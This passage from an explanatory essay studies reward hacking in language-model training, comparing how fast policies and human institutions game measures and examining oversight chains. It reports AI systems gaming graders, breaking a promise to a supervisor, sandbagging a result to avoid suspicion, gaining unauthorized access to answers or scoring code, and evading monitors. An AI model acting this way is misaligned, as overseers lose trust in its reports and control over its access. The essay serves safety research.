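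After that, exploits took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues dated an exploit's onset to when its share of the test answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points and stayed up at the next check. By then, the policy had been rewarded for between 234 and 804 responses using each exploit. In a separate check, the judge accepted every answer without the usual box. The policy began exploiting this at step 150, when it had received about 300 rewards for omitting the box and 38,400 scores in all.

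These runs also give evidence of how much a low starting frequency delays an exploit. The number of steps before onset was almost exactly inversely proportional to the exploit's initial rate of reward, so an exploit that collected rewards ten times more slowly took about ten times as many steps. That resembles the plain softmax update more than the multiplicative one, under which a rare exploit needs only a few extra steps. But the planted shares covered a narrow range, so these runs don't show what happens to an exploit that starts at one in a million.

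A policy can exploit its evaluator much sooner if its ordinary behavior is already close to the exploit. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics, using reward models that check a solution step by step. Within 50 to 100 training steps the policy earned the maximum reward of 1.0, while its accuracy on competition problems dropped to nearly zero. The policy had begun to attempt each problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. The reward model scored the whole text and passed it because it contained a correct solution.

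Independent errors cannot explain why accuracy fell far below its starting level here. The drop fits the case described by Majka and El-Mhamdi, in which the evaluator's errors favor the worst responses. But the exploit also depended on a careless setup. When Rahman and colleagues required exactly one final answer with nothing after it, training with the best of these reward models gave better results than training with the correct answers.

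Without the format rules, a reward model that gave only a final verdict lasted until about step 400, then collapsed in the same sudden way. In another test, the researchers rewarded the policy for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 answers. This worked until about step 150, when the policy learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Some exploits grew gradually. When part of the reward depended on the share of correct steps, the policy split simple operations into many small ones. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 by training step 270.

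### Exploitation by a weak and a strong judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) studies training on open-ended medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric with criteria such as "Lists at least three symptoms", and an AI judge decided which of them a response met. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83 percent of medical criteria. In others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92 percent. The panel played no part in the training.

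The researchers tested the policy every 25 steps on questions held out of training. They took the criteria that the judge credited at each test but not at the previous one, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge | Rejected share, medicine | Rejected share, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39 to 65 percent | Rose from 63 to 75 percent |
| Strong | 15 to 21 percent, no upward trend | 19 to 28 percent, no upward trend |

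The starting figures of 39 and 63 percent need not reflect gaming, because the policy had hardly changed yet and a judge that errs at random will wrongly credit some criteria at any test. The increase is better evidence of gaming, because it shows that a growing share of the apparent progress came from the judge's mistakes. The weak judge gave credit for half of a two-part requirement, or for a point that the response only implied, and the mix of such errors was about the same at the end of training as at the start. The increase was about 25 points for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which agrees with the earlier finding on policy size.

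HealthBench, an outside benchmark in which GPT-4.1 grades responses against rubrics written by physicians, shows when quality began to fall. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The 2022 formula predicts a loss of more than half the gain if distance again grew in proportion to steps. These runs included a KL penalty, which may explain part of the difference. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that level.

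Mahmoud and colleagues also had the panel compare the trained and untrained policies on the medical questions without a rubric. Even when the policy had been trained with the strong judge, the panel preferred the untrained one on 78 percent of the questions. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 86 percent. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer, less accurate and less relevant. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, and under 9 percent penalized errors or unwanted content.

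The measured onset of exploitation therefore depends on the gold score. HealthBench scores showed no damage from 450 steps of training with the strong judge, but HealthBench is also a set of rubrics. The policy ended up worse than it began in the comparisons without a rubric. AI models produced all of these gold scores. On a separate set of answers, the panel members matched the pass-or-fail decisions of medical and scientific experts about as well as experts usually match one another.

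The table below gives the step at which accuracy collapsed, an exploit took hold or quality peaked. Rahman and colleagues used a batch size of 256 and 16 responses per problem. The lower figures for their runs apply if the batch size counts responses, and the higher ones if it counts problems.

| Run | Step | Scored responses by then |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, step-by-step reward model | 50 to 100 | 12,800 to 409,600 |
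| Lyu and colleagues, judge accepting unboxed answers | 150 | 38,400 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, weak judge | 200 | About 410,000 |
| Rahman and colleagues, verdict-only reward model | About 400 | 102,400 to 1.6 million |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, strong judge | None by 450 | More than 900,000 |

The onset of exploitation varies widely, even between evaluators of the same policy on the same task. In experiments with deliberately biased judges, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that onset also varies with the kind of bias.

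### Workers and policies on a common scale

The medical run with the weak judge can be compared with the American job-training program, whose centers timed the closing of trainees' files to raise their scores. The run went through 12,519 prompts 5 times and sampled 16 responses per prompt each time, producing 1,001,520 scored responses in about a day and a half on 16 graphics processors. Quality peaked after about 410,000 responses, or roughly 15 hours.

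The program had about 620 centers, and each received one official score a year. Officials replaced the main measure in 1990, seven or eight years after the program started, and by then the centers had received between 4,340 and 4,960 scores in total. The centers began gaming the measure at some unknown point before 1990.

| | Policy with the weak judge | All job-training centers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores per month | About 20 million | About 52 |
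| Time until the damage or gaming showed | About 15 hours | At most seven or eight years |
| Scores until then | About 410,000 | At most 4,340 to 4,960 |

The policy was up to about 4,800 times faster than the centers in calendar time, but it needed at least 80 times as many scored attempts. Both figures assume that the centers found the trick at the latest possible date. If they had found it in their first year, the policy would have been about 600 times faster in calendar time and would have needed about 660 times as many scored attempts.

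The finding that the policy was faster in calendar time is hard to overturn, because a center that took only a month would still have been about 50 times slower. It fails only for gaming that needs no discovery, such as teachers changing pupils' answers. The finding that the centers needed fewer scored attempts is less certain. The quickest collapse that Rahman and colleagues observed may have taken as few as 12,800 responses, only about three times as many attempts as the centers needed.

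It also depends on counting a year's result as one attempt, although a manager learned something each time a trainee found or lost a job. If each center closed 200 files a year and each file counted as an attempt, the centers together made between 868,000 and 992,000 attempts, more than twice as many as the policy needed. But no single center had all that experience. Every score a policy receives updates the same parameters, while each center learned mainly from its own results, which came to seven or eight official scores or about 1,500 files.

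Other differences make the comparison rougher. The policy's time runs until quality peaks, but a policy can start gaming before that. Some managers had seen similar measures in an earlier program, and the policy had learned from a vast amount of human writing before its first score. The policy's 15 hours also depend on the hardware, and twice as many processors might have halved them. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once, so we don't know how much the peak would move in a second run. They chose GPT-4o-mini as the weak end of the range of judges they considered. A comparison based on their strong judge would give no time for the policy, at least by HealthBench.

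### An experiment that would settle it

The cleanest test would give people and policies the same task and the same evaluator. Suppose researchers recruit 300 nurses and medical students to answer the medical questions from the weak-judge experiment, with each person writing 10 answers a day for 20 days. The researchers randomly assign them to three groups of 100. The first group is paid by the weak judge's score and sees only that score. The second is paid the same way but also sees which criteria the judge credited. The third is paid by the panel's score and is the control, since it has no reason to exploit the weak judge.

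The researchers then train several policies against the weak judge on the same questions, with different random seeds, and another set against the panel. The panel checks every answer, and clinicians grade a sample without a rubric. For each group and policy, the researchers record how many hours and scored attempts it takes for the share of credited criteria that the panel rejects to exceed the control's by 10 percentage points.

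Detecting a gap of that size would take about 400 credited criteria per group at each measurement if answers were independent, and it takes more because answers by the same person resemble one another. A group of 100 people writing 1,000 answers a day, with about 26 criteria per question, would produce about 26,000 decisions by the judge each day, probably enough to date the onset to within a day. Comparing the two groups paid according to the weak judge's decisions would show how much knowing the criteria speeds people up. A fourth group whose members could talk to one another would show how much colleagues add to that speed.

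The policy's early steps need the closest attention. The 300 people would write 60,000 answers in the 20 days. At about 2,000 responses per step, a policy would produce that many in 30 steps, or a little over two hours. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their policy every 25 steps, so almost the whole human experiment would fit between two of their tests. At the beginning, the researchers would have to save and grade the policy after every step. To compare it with a single person, whose 200 answers amount to a tenth of a step, they would have to do this several times within the first step.

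## Whether trained policies can find exploits that need insight

Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune their policy on examples of exploits before further training would spread them. This fits a common claim that trial and reinforcement can make a response more frequent but can't produce one that the policy never gives. A person can think of a trick that nobody has tried. If a policy can't, it won't find an evaluator's obscure weaknesses, however fast it learns to exploit the obvious ones.

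### The sampling limit

Suppose an exploit appears in a share p of responses, and each response is an independent draw. The chance that the exploit never appears in n responses is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

If an exploit has a frequency of one in a million, the chance of never sampling it in 500,000 responses is e^(−0.5), or about 61 percent. The chance is 37 percent in a run of a million responses, about the size of the medical run with the weak judge, and it falls below 5 percent at about three million. For an exploit with a frequency of one in ten million, the chance of never sampling it in 500,000 responses is 95 percent.

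The calculation treats p as fixed, but training changes it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives how much a response's probability changes at each step. Apart from random error, the change is

learning rate × current probability × f,

where f adds up the rewards of the policy's responses to all the training prompts, weighting each by how strongly an update on it also affects the response in question. The current probability is what holds rare exploits back. But f lets a response that the policy has never given become more probable because it resembles responses that scored well. If a judge rewards answers that end with an invitation to ask more, other friendly endings will probably become more common too, including some that it has never scored. Long training runs have also produced models that solve problems which the starting model failed in every sample researchers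 drew. The strict version of the claim is therefore false.

Trained policies are less likely to find an exploit that raises the score only when it is complete than one that earns partial credit along the way. Suppose an exploit needs two unusual features, each of which appears independently in 1 of 1,000 responses, so that both appear together in one in a million. If each feature raises the score a little by itself, as Edgenuity's keywords did, training makes both common, and once each appears in half of the responses, about a quarter contain both. If the features raise the score only in combination, like the two halves of a password, training favors neither, and the exploit stays at one in a million.

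Developers also influence which exploits a policy finds. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that exploration determines which parts of a policy's possible behavior the reward function evaluates. Sampling with less randomness leaves more exploits undiscovered, but probably more good answers too.

### Biases planted in an AI judge

Some tricks can take a policy much longer to discover than others, even when it can easily perform them all. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes CHERRL, an experimental setup with two AI judges. One scores each answer against a rubric to produce the gold score. The other looks only for a planted bias and adds 0.5 to the proxy score whenever it finds the favored feature.

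The researchers planted four biases, favoring particular words, a rigid three-part format, a warm or blessing tone, and self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on two kinds of task, following detailed instructions and answering medical questions, for a total of eight runs. They dated the onset to the first step at which the average proxy score was about 0.1 above the gold score and the favored feature appeared in at least 15 to 30 percent of the top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and reported the most common result.

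| Task | Favored feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Tone | None | – |
| Medical questions | Format | None | – |

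These dates are later than the actual discovery, because with a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 means that a fifth of all answers were already receiving the bonus. The date can also depend heavily on the choice of thresholds. For the format exploit, different thresholds give an onset anywhere from step 301 to step 443.

The odds ratio compares how often a feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploit had taken hold. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both. A ratio of about 0.53 would result if, for example, 12 percent of good answers and 20 percent of bad ones contained self-praise. Features that were more common in good answers generally took hold sooner, presumably because training spread them along with the good answers. Soubki and colleagues saw a similar effect with an accurate reward. When a feature is more common in bad answers,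 the answers' lower rubric scores offset part of its bonus. If self-praising answers scored 0.2 lower on the rubric, the bonus of 0.5 would put them only 0.3 ahead.

This explanation is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers repeated two of the runs, the one with the format bias on instructions and the one with favored words on medical questions, using a smaller and a larger bonus. Both times the order reversed, and the run with the lower odds ratio had the earlier onset. With a bonus of 0.3, the favored-words run had a ratio of 0.79 and an onset at step 133, against 0.88 and step 316 for the format run. With a bonus of 1.0, the figures were 0.87 and step 70 against 0.95 and step 262. The paper reports that a lower ratio meant a later onset at every bonus size, which is not true of this pair. Something else about the task or the bias must also matter.

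The researchers also asked the untrained policy directly for each feature. It supplied the favored words every time, the tone 99 percent of the time, self-praise 95 percent and the format 66 percent. Yet in the instruction task, training never made the tone common, although any answer containing it would have scored half a point more. The policy could easily write a blessing, but it probably did so too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it. The researchers suspect that rarity explains both of the runs without exploitation and that longer training might have changed the result, but they didn't test this or report how often the features appeared at the start. A person who knew about the bonus would have added a blessing to the next answer, much as the Kenyan phone users changed their calls and texts once they saw the formula.

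Exploits that training finds late can still do the most damage. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. After training with the tone bias, which had its onset at step 68, it scored 43.2, compared with 36.1 for the self-praise bias, which had its onset at step 460.

The runs also showed little sign of planning. Two versions of an AI monitor read the policy's reasoning, three examples at each of 16 training steps, and neither reported an exploit in any of the three medical runs where one took hold. A sample this small could miss a plan, but the result is consistent with an exploit spreading without being mentioned in the policy's reasoning. An AI agent that compared answers from different points in training did much better, dating five of the six onsets to within 16 steps.

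### Models that reason about their graders

CHERRL's policy was small. A larger model can reason about the grader, the program that scores its work, so it doesn't have to stumble on a trick that it can work out. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model is hard to identify because it acts like a well-behaved one whenever the grader rewards what users and developers want.

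The researchers, from the safety laboratory Apollo Research and from OpenAI, therefore created a conflict:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as company memos and training manuals, in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and another authority prefers the opposite. The choices were neutral ones, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. They continued training a copy of the model on these documents, without scoring any of its answers. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
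3. They gave both copies programming tasks and compared how often each used a given style.

If the style follows the grader's preference in both copies, the model sides with the grader. The second authority matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users share it. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known authority. A model trained to please the grader shifted 81 percentage points toward the grader's style when its documents set the grader against users. The method worked less well on a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

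The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents instead put two of these other authorities in conflict, the versions differed much less. These results are averages over 14 sets of coding tasks. In two of the four main sets, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

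In a further test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

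| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| Late | 87 percent | 9 percent |

The late version's behavior differed by 78 percentage points between the two sets of documents, even though it had received no scores under either rule. No sampling limit applies here, because the model didn't have to find the rewarded behavior by chance. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations for the change, including that later versions absorb documents better, and concluded that none accounted for it.

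But the documents supplied the rule, so the experiment shows that a model can act on knowledge of its evaluator, not that it can acquire it. In ordinary training, a model can infer how a grader works only from its prompts, the files it can open, and what it learned earlier. These sources often contain clues. Højmark and colleagues report that versions of o3 searched for the grader or read it in up to a third of attempts on some tests. They also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". According to METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation calculated its scores.

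Finding one exploit may also make a model more inclined to look for others. Højmark and colleagues tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and a version of it trained to cheat on software tests. The version trained to cheat shifted toward the grader's style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the average shift was 15 points with this training and 2 without it. If this holds generally, a policy could find its first exploit by chance and later ones partly by reasoning about what the grader checks.

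*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so the failure can't show which part of o3's training mattered, but it counts against treating reward-seeking as an automatic result of reinforcement learning.

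### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

One possible explanation is that reward-seeking is useful in every environment, whereas most exploits work in only one. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

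Suppose each environment has a local trick that appears in 1 of 100 responses at the start. A general habit of working out what the grader rewards appears in 1 of 10,000 responses and scores just as well. Each training step multiplies the odds of a rewarded behavior, relative to an ordinary response, by e^0.1. After 200 steps in a single environment, the odds of both have grown by the same factor, so the local trick still outnumbers the general habit by 100 to 1. If the 200 steps are instead divided evenly among 100 environments, each local trick is rewarded in only two steps, and its odds grow by about 22 percent. The general habit is rewarded in all 200 steps and ends up making up more than 99.9 percent of responses.

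The example assumes that learning the habit in one environment carries over completely to the others. If none of it carried over, the general habit would grow as little as the local tricks. *Physics of RL* finds that, in its toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking win however rare it is at the start. The boundary is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting frequency multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. Whether real models follow this line is an open question, and the Olmo result is a reason for caution.

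Companies want varied training because it makes models useful for more tasks. If the prediction is right, this variety protects an evaluator against local tricks but makes the model more likely to find new tricks by reasoning.

### Gaming without intent

People often game a measure without any strategy. Accounting researchers use the term surrogation for managers treating a measure as if it were the goal. For instance, a manager trying to improve customer satisfaction comes to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler, who coined the term, found that paying managers for a measure strengthens this tendency. But it persists when the payments stop, and even when pursuing the measure costs managers money, so the bonus can't fully explain it. In a later study, giving managers a measure was enough to produce surrogation, even when the researchers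 told them that the measure mattered no more to their pay than other measures.

A manager like this doesn't look for loopholes or hide anything, because he thinks a higher score means he is doing the job well. He resembles CHERRL's policy more than the late version of o3. He is also unlikely to notice when a change in the measure makes a better exploit possible.

Poor research methods can spread with even less thought. Suppose 10 percent of laboratories use small samples, which let them publish 50 percent more papers, and new laboratories copy the methods of existing ones in proportion to how many papers each has published. The odds that a laboratory uses small samples then grow by a factor of 1.5 each generation. The share of laboratories using them rises to 14 percent after one generation and 56 percent after six, although nobody cheats or needs to know that small samples are less reliable.

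Training spreads an exploit by the same arithmetic, but much faster. If a generation of laboratories lasts ten years, the rise from 10 to 56 percent takes sixty years. In CHERRL's medical run with favored words, the share of top-scoring answers that contained them rose from 20 to 60 percent in 18 steps. At that rate, the laboratories' rise would take about 24 steps.

The comparison leaves out the second term of the full Price equation, which covers changes in a trait as it passes from one generation to the next. Soubki and colleagues could set this term to zero because a given response always has the same amount of the trait. But such changes could help laboratories, since a student may learn better statistics than her supervisor used and so pass on a better method than the one she copied.

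### Testing for insight

People and trained models therefore both use blind search and strategy. The sampling limit seriously hinders a small policy whose evaluator gives neither partial credit nor clues, which is probably why CHERRL's policy never exploited two of the biases. It hinders a large model much less if the model can open the grading script and read what it would otherwise have to find by chance. Workers still have an advantage over small policies in foresight, such as preparing for a check that nobody has yet carried out. The Mythos model's deliberately imperfect answer suggests that some large models with such access now have foresight too. But most of the systematic evidence comes from one series of o3 versions, and it is more about acting on knowledge of a grader than acquiring it.

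A direct test would plant a bias that an untrained policy is very unlikely to hit on by chance. Suppose the judge adds 0.5 to the score of any medical answer that ends with the name of a weekday spelled backward, and the untrained policy writes such an ending once in ten million answers. Measuring that frequency by sampling would take tens of millions of answers. Researchers could instead take a few thousand answers, calculate the probability that the model assigns to these endings for each one, and average the results.

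At 2,000 responses per step, a run produces 400,000 responses by step 200, and the chance that it has produced the ending by luck alone by then is about 4 percent. The researchers could train ten small policies and ten large reasoning models against this judge. For half of each group, a file that the policy can open would mention the bonus. They would also train a few policies without the bonus, to check whether backward weekdays become more common for some other reason.

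Nobody could guess this bonus without a clue, so the runs without one check the estimate of how often policies find it by luck. If the ending spread in three of the five runs in which large models could read about the bonus, the probability of that happening by luck would be below 0.1 percent. If it did not also spread among the small policies with the same file, that would suggest the large models found it by reasoning. Starting runs from versions of one model saved early and late in reinforcement learning, as Højmark and colleagues did, would then show whether further training makes a model better at discovering what a grader rewards.

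## How extra levels of evaluation change the speed of exploitation

In recursive reward modeling, a person judges the policy's work with help from an AI assistant, so an exploit has to get past both, which should slow exploitation. But developers also train the assistant against an evaluator of its own, and the assistant can learn to exploit that evaluator.

In the hospital example, a plan scores badly if either the person or the assistant catches its weakness. If both miss it, the plan keeps its high score, and plans like it make up a growing share of what the policy writes.

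Meanwhile, the assistant may learn to make objections that only sound serious and stop mentioning dull but important faults. The evaluator and the assistant then miss more of the same weaknesses while the policy is learning to exploit them. They miss fewer if the assistant keeps training on the policy's latest plans and is rewarded only for finding real faults.

### How many steps an assistant buys

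Suppose 10 percent of a policy's responses contain a flaw that the person evaluating them misses, and an assistant catches four-fifths of these, leaving 2 percent. Suppose also that each training step adds 0.1 to the log-odds of an undetected flaw. Without the assistant, the log-odds start at ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20, and half of all responses contain an undetected flaw after 22 steps. With the assistant, the log-odds start at ln(0.02/0.98), or −3.89, and the share reaches half after 39 steps. The assistant initially removes 80 percent of the undetected flaws but delays this point by only 17 steps. A second assistant that catches four-fifths of the remaining flaws adds about 16 more.

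The delay is much longer under the plain softmax update, which barely reinforces rare responses.

| Undetected flaws at the start | Steps to half, multiplicative update | Steps to half, plain softmax update |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent (person alone) | 22 | about 130 |
| 2 percent (one assistant) | 39 | about 570 |
| 0.4 percent (two assistants) | 55 | about 2,600 |

In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the time before exploitation began was almost inversely proportional to how often the exploit earned rewards at the start. If that holds here, cutting undetected flaws to a fifth would make exploitation take about five times as long to begin. The delay could be even longer if the assistants made undetected flaws so rare that the policy might never produce one.

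The example also assumes that the assistant always catches some kinds of flaw and never catches others. Suppose instead that it sometimes catches every kind. Without the assistant, flawed responses always pass and ordinary responses pass 60 percent of the time. This lead of 0.4 produces the rise of 0.1 per step. An assistant that catches a random quarter of the flaws cuts the lead to 0.15, and flaws then take 59 steps to spread from 10 percent to half of all responses. If it catches more than 40 percent, flawed responses score worse than ordinary ones, so training removes them. On these assumptions, an assistant that catches each kind of flaw half the time protects the evaluator indefinitely, while one that always catches four kinds out of five delays the spread of flaws by 17 steps.

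### Control loss in firms and in training

*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) studies a related problem in firms. In its model, each level of management passes on a constant share of what the level above intended. If the share is 0.9, three levels leave 0.9³, or 73 percent, of the original intention.

An extra level of evaluation can catch mistakes and add its own. If a person misses 10 percent of flaws and an assistant independently misses 20 percent, only 2 percent get past both. However, recursive reward modeling also resembles Williamson's chain of command, because the policy learns what people want partly through an assistant that learned it from another evaluator.

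Williamson's share is also constant over time, whereas training can make each level's loss grow. Suppose each of three levels loses 10 percent of the intention at the start, and each training step adds 0.01 to the log-odds of that loss. After 100 steps, each level passes on 77 percent and the whole chain passes on 45 percent. The chain passes on 17 percent after 200 steps and 3 percent after 300. A developer who measured the chain only at the start would find Williamson's 73 percent. Losses can also grow in a firm as employees learn what their managers check, but the organizational record suggests that this takes months or years.

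Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, analyzed chains in which each trusted AI system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. They had language models play four games in which one model tries to defeat another model's oversight, for example by hiding a backdoor in a program that the other reviews. They rated the models in each role as chess federations rate players. If the overseer's rating is L points above its opponent's, its chance of winning is

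1 / (1 + 10^(−L/400)).

The chain holds only if every level does, so Engels and colleagues multiply the levels' chances of holding. Suppose an overseer has a rating 800 points higher than a system of equal general ability, and the system to be controlled is 1,000 points more capable than the first overseer. If each point of general ability adds one point to a system's rating in either role, dividing the gap into n equal levels gives the overseer a lead of 800 − 1,000/n points at each level.

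| Levels | Overseer's lead at each level | Chance that one level holds | Chance that the chain holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −200 | 24 percent | 24 percent |
| 2 | 300 | 85 percent | 72 percent |
| 3 | 467 | 94 percent | 82 percent |
| 6 | 633 | 97 percent | 86 percent |
| 20 | 750 | 99 percent | 77 percent |

Extra levels of evaluation help at first because they narrow the gap in ability between each overseer and the system it oversees. Beyond about six levels, they mostly add points where oversight can fail. If the overseer is at a disadvantage even against a system of equal ability, a single level is best.

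Engels and colleagues use ratings fitted to their games to estimate how often the best chain would succeed against a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer. Their estimates are 51.7 percent for a debate game, 13.5 percent for the party game Mafia, 10.0 percent for backdoored code and 9.4 percent for a simulated escape by an AI system. The debate result is only slightly better than guessing, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

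They told the models to evade oversight but did not train them to do it, so their scaling laws relate oversight to a system's ability, not to the number of scored attempts. They also treated the levels as independent. Under that assumption, if training raised the opponent's rating by 200 points at each of the six levels in the example, the chance that oversight succeeds at every level would fall from 86 to 62 percent.

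### Judges with the same blind spots

Adding an evaluator helps most if it makes different mistakes from the others. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter policy that judged its own answers to grade-school math problems. The policy answered without working through the problems, which kept its accuracy low and left plenty of wrong answers to study. Training favored answers that the policy, as judge, accepted over ones it rejected. The share it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 percent.

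Zhou then showed the policy's wrong answers to judges not used in training. These judges also accepted more of the wrong answers than before.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own starting model | 65 percent | 91 percent |
| Llama, from another developer | 48 percent | 57 percent |
| Gemma, from a third developer | 76 percent | 92 percent |
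| A larger model from the policy's family | 57 percent | 77 percent |
| Own model, Llama and Gemma all agree | 44 percent | 55 percent |

The policy must have found answers that look right to language models generally, because it could not have learned the quirks of judges it had never trained against. Training against all three families at once did not help. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent, and a fourth judge outside the training accepted 85 percent, up from 56.

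Each of these runs was also very short, with at most two rounds of 128 questions and four answers per question, or about 1,000 scored answers. The job-training centers had received more yearly scores than that by the time officials replaced their main measure, so a policy doesn't always need more scored attempts than organizations do. But Zhou's judge accepted 65 percent of wrong answers before training began, so the policy had little left to discover.

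Exploits do not always carry over from one judge to another. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), exploits found against two judges partly worked against a judge from another family, but those found against a third judge hardly did. An assistant from a different developer could therefore help, but its mistakes may not be independent.

Judges can also reject the same good answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" half a point. The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states that one of the models, Llama, answered correctly. A strict AI judge rejected eleven of these answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98 percent of the former-state capitals it had named correctly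 before, including Rome for the Roman Empire, although it still named present-day capitals. Training with a majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss, because the judges rejected the same answers.

The two models picked up only some of their judges' mistakes. When a judge wrongly accepted a single answer, only about 9 percent of the effect carried over to new questions. A judge's doubt about a whole kind of question spread much further, and the trained model often became more extreme than the judge. Llama refused between 62 and 95 percent of the former-state capitals that its judge would have accepted. If developers used such a model as the assistant for the next level, it would start with a stronger version of its judge's bias. Yue and Vance did not test that step, but their result gives reason to expect some errors to grow from one level to the next.

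### True answers for a few prompts

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) offers a defense that takes less compute than extra judges and, despite its name, has only one level of evaluation. A policy answers a mathematics problem, and an evaluator answers a general question about the answer, such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to "Yes". When the policy served as its own evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, almost exactly as in runs with an answer key.

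Rentschler and Roberts then continued the training well past that point. Accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the policy's solutions filled up with empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the judgments of four models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Showing the evaluator the true answer for 10 percent of prompts kept accuracy stable, and with 1 percent it slipped only slightly.

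A calculation with invented numbers shows how so few true answers could be enough. Suppose the reward is the natural log of the probability the evaluator gives that an answer is correct. Late in training, the evaluator gives an honest correct answer 95 percent, for a reward of −0.05, and a persuasive wrong answer 99.9 percent, for a reward close to zero, so the exploit gains 0.05. When the evaluator has the true answer, it gives the wrong answer 1 percent, for a reward of −4.6, while an honest answer loses almost nothing. The policy can't tell from its prompt whether the evaluator has the true answer. With true answers on 10 percent of prompts, the exploit loses 0.46 and gains 0.045 on average, so training removes it. With 1 percent, the loss and the gain nearly cancel. If the reward were the probability itself, a wrong answer could lose at most one point, and developers would need true answers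 on about 5 percent of prompts to cancel the gain.

For recursive reward modeling, this suggests that a small supply of trustworthy judgments may protect an evaluator better than another level of AI evaluation. But developers would use recursion for tasks where such judgments are scarce. Zhou found that requiring the judge to write down its own answer before considering the policy's reduced its acceptance of wrong answers from 72 to about 1 percent. This defense has a similar limit, because the judge must be able to solve the problem itself. On programming tasks, the smallest judge did worse with this rule because most of its own solutions were wrong. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more vulnerable to exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence.

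### Critics that please their own evaluator

Training an assistant can itself produce exploits. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained critics to compare two responses, criticize both and choose the better one. A critic rewarded only for choosing correctly can simply guess between the two. Even when strong models chose correctly, their criticisms were often flawed, 26 percent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers therefore also rewarded criticisms that resembled those of human reviewers.

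The researchers first rewarded the critic for covering as many of the human reviewer's points as possible. It learned to write a great many criticisms, which raised its training reward but lowered its performance on benchmarks. They switched to a measure that also penalized superfluous points, but in long runs the critic learned to repeat the same criticism. Its responses became extremely long, its reward for criticism rose, and its choices got worse. The researchers then instructed the model that scores criticisms to check for repetition first.

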